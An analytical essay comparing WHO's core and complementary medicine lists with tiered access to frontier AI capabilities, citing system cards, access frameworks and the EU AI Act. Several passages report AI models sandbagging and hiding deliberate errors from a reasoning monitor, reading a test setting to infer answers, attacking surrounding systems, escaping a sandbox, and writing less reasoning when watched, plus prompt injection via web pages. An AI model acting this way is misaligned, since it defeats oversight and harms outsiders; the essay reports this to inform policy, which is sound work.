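| Correcting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, one of them only after the adjustment for refusals. OpenAI rated it High in biology as a precaution, and noted that laboratory studies might change that conclusion. In these "uplift" studies, researchers measure how much a model helps people do real laboratory work, which makes them the closest thing to a clinical trial. The question tests are more like a laboratory assay of a drug, which can give promising results without showing that the drug helps patients.

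Astra scored below the thresholds on all four current tests for Critical biology. In one, it had to predict how well variants of a gene therapy virus would assemble, and the correlation between its ranking and the measured results was 0.528, against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls this threshold preliminary and based it on guidance from internal and external experts, so a gap this small does not mean much. OpenAI is retiring an older test of protein binding, in which some unfinished versions of the model had worked out from the name of a setting on the test computer how many answers were correct.

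A model, unlike a drug, might deliberately do badly when tested. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it underperforms unprompted. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly. A low score on a dangerous task is therefore weak grounds for putting that task on a core list.

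Testing itself can also be dangerous. Earlier in the summer, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then isolated its test environments more strictly and stopped some frontier training for two weeks.

These evaluations also provide little evidence of benefit, which WHO's committee considers before tiers. A high score for writing exploits shows that a model may be dangerous and may be useful to a security team, but not whether the team ends up with safer software. To call a capability essential, a committee would want evidence such as the share of flaws that users repaired with it, compared with the share they repaired using cheaper tools.

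The last step also requires judgement, and Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Google also considers rival models, reasoning that its own release adds less risk if a similar public model has few safeguards. WHO also compares medicines with their alternatives, but a poor alternative doesn't lower the safety standard for a new drug.

Two committees working from a vague threshold could easily put the same capability in different tiers. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The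 study graded written commitments, so a company's practice may be better or worse, and several of the policies have changed since. Anthropic (2026), which had the highest score, published a new version in February. Stelling, Murray and colleagues also warn that comparisons with competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

### Duties that fall on the developer

When a model crosses a threshold, nearly all the resulting duties fall on its developer. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set out the safeguards the company needed at each capability level and committed it to pause if they were not ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI's response to Astra was also mostly internal. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

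Users appear in these frameworks mainly as a source of risk. Google lists user verification as one possible safeguard, alongside safety training, monitoring, account moderation, work against jailbreaks and bug bounties, but does not specify what staff or equipment a verified user should have. A hospital that learned Astra was Critical in cybersecurity would know that the model was dangerous if misused, but not whether its own three-person IT department could use it safely.

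The access programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic fill some of this gap with rules on identity, account security and, less often, expertise. But no published reasoning connects those rules to the test results. Astra's exploit scores don't indicate how many people should share access or what training they need. A list modelled on WHO's would have to make that connection for each entry, and three proposals partly do so.

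### Access policies, 2024

The oldest of the three comes from Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*. At the time, OpenAI's framework allowed for restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as one. Kembery and Reed proposed that each company publish a "responsible access policy" with three parts:

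1. The company tests what a model can do under each style of access, such as chatting with it, training it further or downloading its weights.
2. It assesses the goals, skills and resources of each group of users, such as government testers, research organisations and the public.
3. It commits in advance to the conditions under which it will grant or withdraw each style of access for each group.

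The company would set out the results in a grid of access styles and user groups. OpenAI's release of Astra would fill only part of the grid. OpenAI announced that a small group of testers would get the advanced cyber capabilities first, followed by Daybreak Blue customers. It did not announce which results would allow wider access or cause it to withdraw access.

The main objection is that the procedure sets no standard for the decision, so a company could complete every step and still give a dangerous capability to almost anyone, or withhold a harmless one. Kembery and Reed also expected companies to struggle to model what malicious users might do, which leaves little evidence about the groups that matter most. The third step is still worth adopting, because a security team that builds its work around a restricted model needs to know what could cause it to lose access.

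### Managed access to biology tools

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has a more specific scheme. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) covers specialised models trained on biological data, such as those that predict protein structures or design viruses for gene therapy. It gives each tool one of four risk levels and sets access conditions that depend on whether a user downloads the tool or sends requests to a copy that the developer hosts.

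| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | The same, with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | The same, with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Hosting lowers the requirements by one step at every level above the lowest, because the developer can watch for misuse and keep its safeguards in place.

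Carter and Butchello give the example of a model that designs variants of the adeno-associated virus to escape a patient's existing immunity. They rate it medium because gene therapy needs such variants and the model is unlikely to work for other viruses. To use a hosted copy, a biologist would need little more than a working email address and a connection to a suitable institution. To download the model, she would also have to show identification or speak to someone by phone or video, give evidence that she belonged to the scientific community, and complete a training module on misuse if one existed. The conditions therefore depend on the tool's form, as they do for some drugs on WHO's list.

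Carter and Butchello's interviewees were most concerned about fairness. Legitimacy checks tend to favour well-known institutions over new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the global South. Carter and Butchello recommend flexible criteria, and one interviewee wanted a person, rather than software, to review the evidence. Hosting also helps, because a small laboratory does not have to buy powerful computers or employ someone to install the model. But a reviewer may still ask for more evidence from an unfamiliar institute than from a famous university.

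Carter and Butchello's scheme is also hard to extend to a general model such as Astra. A tool that only designs viral shells can have one risk level, but Astra can explain how vaccines work, correct a virology experiment and edit a novel. The risk levels would fit better if each applied to a task rather than to a whole model.

### The highest of four ratings

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain give a formula for assigning tiers. Tier 1 is for learning and is open to anonymous users. Tier 2 is for research and development, with registration and identity checks that become stricter as capability rises. Tier 3 is for frontier systems and is open only to vetted organisations with an approved purpose. An assessor rates a system from 1 to 3 on each of four axes:

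- capability (C), judged from training compute, general benchmarks and tests of dangerous abilities;
- autonomy (A), on a scale that runs from answering prompts to acquiring resources or creating other agents;
- domain (D), meaning how serious the consequences could be where people use the system, for instance in defence or finance;
- usage and safety (S), meaning its declared purpose and the evidence that its safeguards work.

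The tier is the highest of the four ratings, T = max(T<sub>C</sub>, T<sub>A</sub>, T<sub>D</sub>, T<sub>S</sub>). A system rated 2 for capability, 3 for autonomy and 1 on the other axes would go in Tier 3.

Similarly, a medicine is complementary under WHO's definition if it has any one of the listed infrastructure needs. But WHO applies its test to one form of a drug for one use, whereas Toh and Jain apply theirs to a whole system.

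Suppose a novelist wants Astra to edit a chapter. Tests of dangerous abilities matter most at the boundary between Tiers 2 and 3, so Astra's Critical rating would put it in Tier 3, and the novelist would need to use it through a vetted organisation. The novelist's harmless purpose would not change this, because under the formula a purpose can raise a tier but never lower it. OpenAI's safeguards would help little, since good evidence of safety widens access only within the tier.

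Toh and Jain could reply that safeguards fail, so a single jailbreak of a public system with a Critical capability may lead to disaster. This argument is serious if the filters are weak or someone could steal the weights. But if the filters work, the rule shuts out many people for little gain in safety. Toh and Jain accept that restricting frontier systems concentrates capability in fewer hands, and they rely on a broad Tier 2 to limit the harm from this.

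Another formula in the same paper suits a hosted model better. In it, X is the breadth of access, from 0 for nobody to 1 for anonymous downloads, and K is the strength of the controls, which falls as access widens. R is the expected harm, given K and the system's capability, autonomy and domain. The permitted access is the largest X that keeps R within the limit a regulator sets, so a developer could gain wider access by building better filters. But nobody can yet measure R with much confidence, whereas an assessor can apply the four ratings today.

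### Whole systems or separate capabilities

A single tier for Astra would hide large differences in what users can do with the same weights under different safeguards and on different tasks. In OpenAI's tests of writing exploits to prove that a flaw was real, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks with ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For tasks that imitated an attacker, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. But on a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, many of them outside the programme's purpose, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue.

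Assigning each capability its own tier is more accurate, but it depends on software that can tell one task from another. Attackers can exploit this by dividing a forbidden task into steps that look harmless. OpenAI warns that a user can combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products to do something harmful. The developer may therefore have to restrict an account even though each of its requests was acceptable on its own.

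Nobody can enforce separate tiers on a model with open weights. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. A developer deciding whether to publish weights must therefore judge everything the model could do without its safeguards. After publication, a list could still serve as advice, as WHO's does, and a hospital could use it to look up the staff and equipment it needs to run an open model safely.

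For a hosted model, the sensible unit to assign to a tier is a combination of model version, safeguards, tools, task and setting. WHO's entries are similarly specific.

### An illustrative list

The five entries below are invented examples that no company or committee has adopted. They are based on GPT-6 Astra as released in September 2026. "Core" means an ordinary user can do the task safely with the standard safeguards. "Complementary" means the task is valuable but needs the infrastructure named beside it.

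| Task and setting | Safeguards and tools | Tier | Infrastructure | Review if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering health and textbook biology questions, for anyone | Ordinary safeguards, web search | Core | An ordinary account | The model refuses many more harmless questions, or gives more help with dangerous ones |
| Repairing flaws in one's own code, in any organisation | Ordinary safeguards, code editor, test programs | Core | Backups and a person who approves changes | Repairs often break working software, or the safeguards change |
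| Proving that a flaw in one's own system can be exploited, in a security team | Daybreak Blue, debugging tools | Complementary | An isolated test network, secure accounts, and staff who can understand the exploit and repair the flaw | An exploit escapes the test network, or a new version is more capable |
| Correcting dual-use biology experiments, in a research laboratory | Approved biology access, no control of laboratory equipment | Complementary | Biosafety review, suitable containment and a named supervisor | The model passes a test for Critical biology, or someone connects it to a laboratory robot |
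| Managing live business systems for days at a time, in a company | Ordinary safeguards, automatic monitoring, limited passwords and permissions | Complementary | Activity logs, a way to reverse changes, and someone on call who can stop the agent | The agent acts without permission, gains new tools or loses its monitoring |

The first and fourth entries divide biology between the tiers. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards on answered 95.3% of harmless biology requests and refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse. The high answer rate supports core status for everyday questions, but Astra also answered about one in six of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, which is a reason to keep reviewing that status.

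For laboratory work, the evidence is Astra's High rating, which suggests that the model could help both honest and dishonest researchers. The review trigger about robots follows Carter and Butchello's warning that AI tools connected to laboratory equipment may create additional risk. A model that only gives advice still needs a person to carry out each step.

Repairing code is in the core tier because mistakes mostly affect the user's own software, and an ordinary test program will catch many of them. OpenAI reports that Astra completed all its tasks in finding, analysing and patching flaws with Daybreak Blue access, but this published evidence is weaker than it may seem because most users would not have that access. A committee would need the results under ordinary safeguards and a measure of how many repairs lasted. It would also have to accept that the model often cannot determine whose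 code it is reading.

Exploit validation is the clearest candidate for the complementary tier. The jump from 2.4% to 92% shows that the restricted version gives defenders a capability mostly unavailable in the ordinary version. The entry requires an isolated network because a working exploit can do damage outside the test, as happened to Hugging Face. It also requires someone who can repair the flaw, which the access programmes do not require. Volunteer maintainers who have nobody to do the repairs should get help with them rather than be refused access.

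The last entry is the closest to a complementary medicine. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Some flags remained, so the user needs a way to notice and reverse bad actions. OpenAI's monitor can pause many conversations automatically, although it may miss a problem or react after the harm is done. It does not cover one of the model's programming interfaces, and in another it cannot pause certain requests. A company that connects its agent through either interface would need stronger controls of its own, even though the model is the same.

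Some of these choices are debatable. A committee might make code repair complementary for a hospital, where a faulty change could interrupt care, and leave it core for a shop. Writing down the required infrastructure and the trigger lets a critic dispute a particular requirement.

### What belongs on neither tier

Most uses of AI would not appear on the list, just as WHO leaves out many safe and effective medicines that meet no priority need. Editing a novel would be left out for that reason, but novelists could still use AI for it.

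Other tasks would not be on the list because the model does them badly. In the protein-binding test that OpenAI is retiring, Astra had to pick the one design in five that would bind to its target, and it scored 0%. The test had faults, but a developer who wanted this capability on the list would first have to produce better results. A better laboratory would not make the model's predictions more accurate.

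A third group consists of tasks that no honest user needs, such as building a biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to help with these tasks, even for approved customers. Toh and Jain go further and propose a ceiling, C ≤ C<sub>max</sub>, above which nobody should build or deploy a system, regardless of who would use it.

Defects in the model itself are a different problem, which the developer has to fix even though a capable and honest user may have a good reason to want the model. Suppose a model falls short of its developer's standards in alignment tests, which check whether it acts as its developer and users intend. Putting it in the complementary tier would be like sending a contaminated batch of medicine to specialist hospitals because they have better doctors, instead of having the manufacturer fix the batch.

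The changes OpenAI made before releasing GPT-6 Astra were of this kind, since no customer could have retrained the model or delayed a training run. OpenAI trained Astra to respect security restrictions, then checked whether it would cheat by attacking the surrounding computer systems when given the hardest tasks from the test involved in the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it also held back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence of alignment.

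A defect and a manageable risk differ in degree. Every current model makes mistakes, and a company can limit the damage with backups and narrow permissions, as a hospital manages the side effects of a cancer drug. But these precautions work only if the user can see what is going wrong. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the model wrote down much less of it, and the monitor missed some of the attacks. A second monitor that also had access to the model's actions detected all of them. A customer with only the first kind of monitor could meet every condition on the list and still not know that the agent had broken into another system.

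## Whom the conditions protect

The conditions for complementary medicines mostly protect patients from well-intentioned clinics that lack the means to use a medicine safely. A clinic that gives clozapine without a laboratory to count white blood cells endangers the patient. Access rules for AI in cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, mostly protect other people from the user. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the victims are people who never used the model.

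A doctor can explain the risks of clozapine to a patient, who may reasonably accept them if other drugs haven't worked. But nobody asks hospital patients to accept the risk that a stranger will misuse an AI model, and they gain nothing from the stranger's access. A developer therefore can't deal with misuse by warning its users, as a drug company can with some side effects.

### What training does to each danger

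Training makes honest users safer. A nurse who has learned to read blood counts is less likely to miss a falling count, and a security engineer who understands exploits is less likely to crash a live system by accident. But the same training could make a dishonest engineer better at breaking into systems.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer offers a course to 1,000 users of a model that can write exploits. Without the course, 40 of them would each cause an accident costing $50,000. The course halves the number of accidents, which saves $1 million. But one user wants to attack other people's systems, and a successful attack would cost the victims $10 million. If the course raises that user's chance of success from 10% to 30%, it adds $2 million to the expected damage, twice what it saves. If the developer first vets applicants and has a 90% chance of catching that user, the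 added expected damage falls to $200,000 and the course is worth giving.

WHO can count specialist training as a safeguard without asking whether the specialist is honest, because few doctors want to hurt their patients and countries deal with dishonest staff through licensing and criminal law. They use narcotics control to deal with the diversion of drugs such as morphine. Good training makes a dishonest doctor more dangerous too, but a doctor who wants to hurt patients usually harms them one at a time, while an intruder can use the same exploit on many networks.

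AI developers still have reasons to ask for certificates. A certificate takes time to earn, which deters some impostors, and its holder has a career to lose. The requirement also keeps out malicious novices, who may gain the most from a model that supplies skills they lack. These benefits come from screening applicants, since the training behind a certificate would not make a malicious applicant safer.

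### Medicines that can harm other people

Some medicines harm people other than the patient, so the contrast with AI is not absolute. Valproic acid can cause birth defects, and nitrous oxide, an anaesthetic gas, is a major source of air pollution from health facilities that pipe it from a central supply. WHO addresses each problem in a note beside the medicine's entry. The note for nitrous oxide recommends cylinders at the point of care instead of pipes. Neither harm determines the tier, since nitrous oxide is a core medicine and valproic acid is in both tiers.

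For leprosy, WHO also relies on packaging. Health workers should never give leprosy drugs singly, because the bacteria can then become resistant. WHO can supply the right combinations free of charge in colour-coded blister packs, so a worker in a small clinic doesn't have to assemble them. The packs reduce the skill a clinic needs, much as an AI developer's safeguards can prevent a mistake that the user would have missed. Anyone could still take a single drug out of the pack. Health workers have no reason to do so, whereas an attacker has a reason to get around an AI model's filters.

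### Antibiotics and resistance

Antibiotics are the best test of whether WHO's approach can protect people other than the patient. An antibiotic kills the bacteria that are sensitive to it and leaves resistant ones to multiply and spread, so a course that cures one patient may make the drug slightly less useful to others. In 2023, about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide was resistant to antibiotics, according to WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026).

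In 2017 WHO developed the AWaRe (Access, Watch and Reserve) classification to help governments monitor antibiotic use and set targets. It sorts antibiotics by their effect on resistance and by how carefully doctors should use them. The table shows how many entries in each group are on the core and complementary lists, excluding the separate sections for tuberculosis and leprosy.

| Group | Which antibiotics | How doctors should use them | Core | Complementary |
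|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Active against many common bacteria, with less potential for resistance | As first or second choices for common infections | 20 | 0 |
| Watch | More potential for resistance | As first or second choices for a limited number of infections, with monitoring | 9 | 3 |
| Reserve | Active against dangerous bacteria that resist several drugs | As a last resort, when the alternatives have failed or are unsuitable | 0 | 9 |

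Some entries do not fit the idea that WHO uses the complementary list to limit resistance, although the counts suggest that it does. The 600-milligram tablet of linezolid, a Reserve antibiotic, is on the complementary list for general infections and on the core list for tuberculosis, even though bacteria can become resistant in either use. Ceftriaxone, an injection for meningitis and severe pneumonia, is on the core list and in the Watch group. A basic health system needs it, and doctors should use it carefully.

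An AI list could copy this use of two labels, with one for the infrastructure an honest user needs and the other for the danger the capability poses to outsiders. A student needs no special equipment to read an explanation of how a piece of malware works, so explaining malware could be a core capability. The developer might still want to watch for people who ask for such explanations while preparing an attack.

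Experts disagree about how to assign antibiotics to WHO's groups. In May 2025, the Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership (GARDP), a non-profit that develops new treatments, asked WHO's committee for new definitions that better reflected clinical practice. It objected that WHO defined Reserve antibiotics "based solely on activity against multidrug-resistant pathogens" (GARDP, 2025). An AI list would raise a similar dispute if a committee classified a capability by test scores alone and ignored how people used it.

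### The target for Access antibiotics

Governments agreed at a United Nations meeting in 2024 that at least 70% of the antibiotics people use worldwide should come from the Access group by 2030, according to WHO. They also aim to cut deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10% from their 2019 level.

CIDRAP's *WHO: Global data highlight overuse of broad-spectrum antibiotics* reports that Access antibiotics made up 52% of 16.6 billion daily doses in 2022. Only 19 of the 60 countries and areas in the data had reached the new target of 70%, and 35 had reached the earlier target of 60%. If the total stayed the same, doctors would have to replace about 3 billion daily doses of other antibiotics with Access ones to meet the new target.

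A share can also improve without any reduction in the antibiotics that cause most concern. A country that uses 60 Access doses for every 40 others could reach 70% by adding 34 Access doses. Some of the extra doses might go to patients who had gone without treatment, which would be a gain, but others might go to people with colds, whom antibiotics don't help.

It is also unclear whether using fewer antibiotics would save many lives in the near future. *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) compared antibiotic use with resistance in 114 countries from 2000 to 2018. It estimated that 10% less use would be associated with about 38,000 fewer deaths from resistance a year, or 0.5% of all deaths from bacterial disease. In sub-Saharan Africa, where the risk of dying from bacterial disease is highest, the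 figure was 0.34%. The estimates rely on associations between countries' antibiotic use and resistance, and poorer countries supplied less of the data, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. But if the estimates are roughly right, a rule that stopped even a small share of patients from getting treatment they needed could cause more deaths than it prevented.

To restrict antibiotics without harming patients, doctors need to know which infections are resistant. Many countries can't provide that information. In the survey WHO published in November 2026, 173 countries had a plan against resistance, but only 22% of countries had funded and fully carried out their plan. Just 36% had a national reference laboratory equipped to test the selected bacteria and fungi, and 63% had guidelines on the proper use of antibiotics. Without a laboratory, a doctor often has to guess whether a patient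 needs a Reserve antibiotic. Protecting other people from resistance therefore depends on much the same equipment as protecting the patient.

### AWaRe as a model for AI misuse

AWaRe suits AI misuse better than the core and complementary lists in one respect, because WHO designed it with harm to other people in mind. Doctors should use its Reserve antibiotics only when the alternatives won't do. Similarly, a company that applies for Anthropic's highest tier of cyber access must explain what it cannot do with the tier below. Such a rule limits how often anyone uses the most dangerous version without denying it to those who need it.

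In other respects AWaRe is a poor model for misuse. Resistance develops over millions of prescriptions, most of them written by people trying to help, while a single person may cause a cyberattack on purpose. A health ministry can judge its success by averages, because moving most prescriptions to Access antibiotics should slow the growth of resistance even if a few doctors ignore the advice. An AI developer can't rely on averages in the same way, because even if 99.9% of requests were harmless, one of the rest could help someone attack a power grid.

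Overuse and deliberate misuse need different remedies. Health ministries discourage overuse largely by giving doctors guidelines and data on their own prescribing. These help a doctor who wants to prescribe well, but an attacker would ignore them. To prevent deliberate misuse, an AI developer needs ways to refuse requests and close accounts, just as narcotics authorities need ways to stop a shipment.

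AWaRe would be more useful for harms that honest AI users cause together. Suppose thousands of people ask a model to search open-source software for flaws and then send unchecked reports to volunteer maintainers. Each false report might waste an hour, and enough of them could bury the reports of real flaws. Because the senders mean no harm, a developer could reduce the problem by teaching them to check each finding and by publishing the share of reports that turn out to be correct.

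### Trained overseers and the EU AI Act

The comparison with complementary medicines works best when the user is honest and the danger is that the model will make a mistake. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, may delete the wrong files or go beyond its instructions. This can harm outsiders, as when agents in a cybersecurity test compromised Hugging Face's systems. But an honest company wants to prevent such accidents, so training its staff and monitoring the agent reduce the danger to everyone.

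The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, takes this approach with systems it classifies as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use, for instance in hiring or policing, and others because they are part of a regulated product such as a medical device. The Act calls an organisation that uses such a system a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the text of the deployer's duties, which include the following:

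- The deployer must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and support them.
- It must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works.
- If it has reason to think that even correct use may be dangerous, it must suspend the system and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must report serious incidents immediately.
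- It must keep any automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

The duties on training and monitoring resemble the requirements in WHO's definition of the complementary list. The main difference is that they are legally binding, while a hospital can ignore WHO's tier without breaking any international rule. They are also less strict than the clozapine programme was on paper, because Article 26 does not generally require a deployer to prove its staff's competence before each use.

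An employer could meet the oversight duty on paper by giving somebody the title of AI supervisor. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns companies that an organisational chart is not enough. They need to name the reviewer, define when that person should intervene, and record what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Even then, the reviewer may be too slow. A doctor may have a week between a patient's blood counts, but an AI agent can take hundreds of actions while the reviewer reads its last report. So a company needs to train the reviewer and also limit what the agent can do without approval.

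No deployer has to comply with Article 26 yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Article 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and public authorities must make systems intended for public authorities comply by 2 August 2030.

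The EU also softened a separate training duty that covers all AI systems. Employers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must take measures to support staff knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This duty is much weaker than WHO's requirement for a trained specialist for some complementary medicines.

Article 26 will also leave out many frontier AI agents. A company that lets an agent maintain its ordinary business software will usually not be using a high-risk system, even if the underlying model is one of the most capable. The company could adopt the same precautions voluntarily, as a hospital can follow WHO's advice.

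### Separating error from misuse

Article 26 also has a rule on misuse that relies on outside permission instead of training. When police use AI to identify a person from recorded images in a targeted search for someone suspected or convicted of a crime, they must request permission, either beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. The first identification of a possible suspect from objective facts is exempt. If refused, the police must stop and delete the personal data linked to that use. They must also record each use and submit annual reports. Training can help an officer avoid identifying the wrong person, but it won't stop one who wants to track a political opponent.

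Other rules on misuse apply mainly to the developer. An EU ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. Under the regulation, the ban can cover a general image system if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Safeguards might include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Users break the ban if they set out to make such images, but not if the system produces one by accident.

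Error and misuse can also occur together. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page that cause an honest company's agent to send the attacker confidential files. The attacker acts deliberately, but the attack works because the model mistakes the hidden text for a legitimate instruction. Vetting the company would not prevent this. The developer can train the model to ignore such text, and the company can keep the agent away from files it doesn't need.

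A committee drawing up an AI list could therefore record who has to meet each condition and which danger it addresses. Most conditions for complementary medicines would go in the top left cell of the table below, and most requirements in the cyber and biology access programmes in the bottom row.

| | Protection by the user | Protection by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Error** | A hospital has a trained employee watch an agent that books appointments and stop it if it cancels the wrong ones. | An automatic monitor pauses a coding agent that goes beyond its task. |
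| **Misuse** | A research institute checks which employees can use a restricted biology model and removes those who no longer need it. | An image service blocks requests for fake nude pictures of real people. |

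## A fixed medicine and a changing model

WHO can revise its list every two years because most of the products on it stay the same in between. A 500-milligram paracetamol tablet made next year will contain the same amount of the same molecule as one made this year. An AI developer, however, can change a model without renaming it, or change only its safeguards. A committee that sorted AI capabilities into tiers would therefore have to work out how long each decision stayed valid.

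### What stays the same in a medicine

A manufacturer sets limits for a medicine's molecule, dose and form in a specification and tests each batch against it. Doctors can therefore use trial results from one batch when they treat patients with another batch.

The same reasoning applies to copies made by other companies. Before approving a generic tablet, a regulator usually wants a study in volunteers that compares it with the original. The study measures how much of the drug reaches the blood and how high its concentration rises. For both measures, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of copy to original must generally lie between 80% and 125%. If it does, the generic's maker can rely on the original's trials.

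A medicine can stop working as intended even if its molecule stays the same. In 1998 Abbott's capsules of ritonavir, an HIV drug, began to fail quality tests because the drug had started to crystallise in a new form that dissolved poorly. Its chemical formula had not changed, but patients would have absorbed less of it. Abbott had to stop supplying the capsules and develop a new formulation. It discovered the problem because it had a fixed standard for how the capsules should dissolve.

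### What changes around the molecule

A medicine's needs can change even when the medicine does not. Chloroquine is the same drug it was in the 1950s. It once cured most malaria, but the deadliest malaria parasite became resistant to it across most of the world. WHO now lists it as a treatment only for vivax malaria, which a different parasite species causes.

New safety evidence can lead WHO to add a requirement and later remove it. In 2018, researchers in Botswana reported serious defects of the brain or spine in four of 426 babies, or 0.9%, whose mothers had been taking the HIV drug dolutegravir when they conceived. WHO advised clinics to offer contraception to women starting the drug. A year later, the count was five in 1,683, or 0.3%, and WHO recommended dolutegravir as a first choice for all adults.

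Better products and tests can reduce what a clinic needs. Oxytocin, which prevents dangerous bleeding after childbirth, has to be refrigerated. In 2019 WHO added to its list a heat-stable form of carbetocin, which prevents the same bleeding and can be used in clinics without reliable electricity. A cartridge test for tuberculosis that WHO endorsed in 2010 detects resistance to a main drug in about two hours, instead of the weeks it takes to grow the bacteria in a laboratory.

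Prices also fall, which can affect a medicine's tier under WHO's clause on cost. A year of HIV treatment cost more than $10,000 in 2000 and now costs less than $100 in many poorer countries.

Most of these changes took years, and people outside the manufacturer could see them in trials, resistance surveys or price lists. A committee that meets every two years can keep up with such changes reasonably well.

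### What changes in a model

Customers of a hosted AI model receive its answers over the internet and cannot inspect its weights or filters. The developer can change either at any time.

A model changes most visibly when a new version is released. In a test by Anthropic and Mozilla, a model starts from known crashes in version 147 of the Firefox browser and tries to turn them into working exploits. The test leaves out some of the browser's protections. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%). Mythos 5.1, released 12 weeks later, succeeded in 245 (98.0%). The cheaper Opus 5 succeeded in 131 (52.4%).

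Users may also need to take different precautions with a new version. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, and also found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. A security team that had tested its sandbox with an earlier model would need to test it again. The next version may be easier to contain, since *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an improvement.

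Changes to safeguards are harder for customers to detect. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) recounts that users thought Fable 5 had become less capable in July, and that outside testers then found the weights were the same but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to the older Opus 4.8. This is one blogger's account, and Anthropic had designed its system to notify users of such switches. But paddo also cites a gap that Anthropic itself published. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cyber safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

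Some announcements are also easy to miss. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic added a changelog to the model's system card, noting that the earlier text had described the initial version of the safeguards for work on developing frontier language models. A customer who had read the card on launch day would have had to reread it to learn this.

Users can also change a model's abilities by letting it use more tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Lyptus Research measured the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete, based on how long the tasks would take a person. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex reached 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The weights were identical, so a committee that tested the model only at the lower limit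 would have seriously underestimated it.

A model's performance also depends on the software around it, often called scaffolding. The ExploitBench test divides each attack into 16 measurable steps. Anthropic first let Mythos 5.1 stop at any point, and it completed an average of 11.80 steps. When the testing software told it to continue after it stopped early, the average rose to 12.61. The gain was small, but it came from a single automatic message. Giving a model new tools, such as live network access, could also change how much harm a mistake would do.

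Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which has the same base model as GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as attributing every gain to further training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the new model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities.

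Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites research in which training on harmless examples weakened them. Toh and Jain therefore argue that a safety test of a base model does not apply to versions that other people make from it. A hospital that trained a model on its own records would need to repeat the tests, even if it did not intend to change the model's behaviour.

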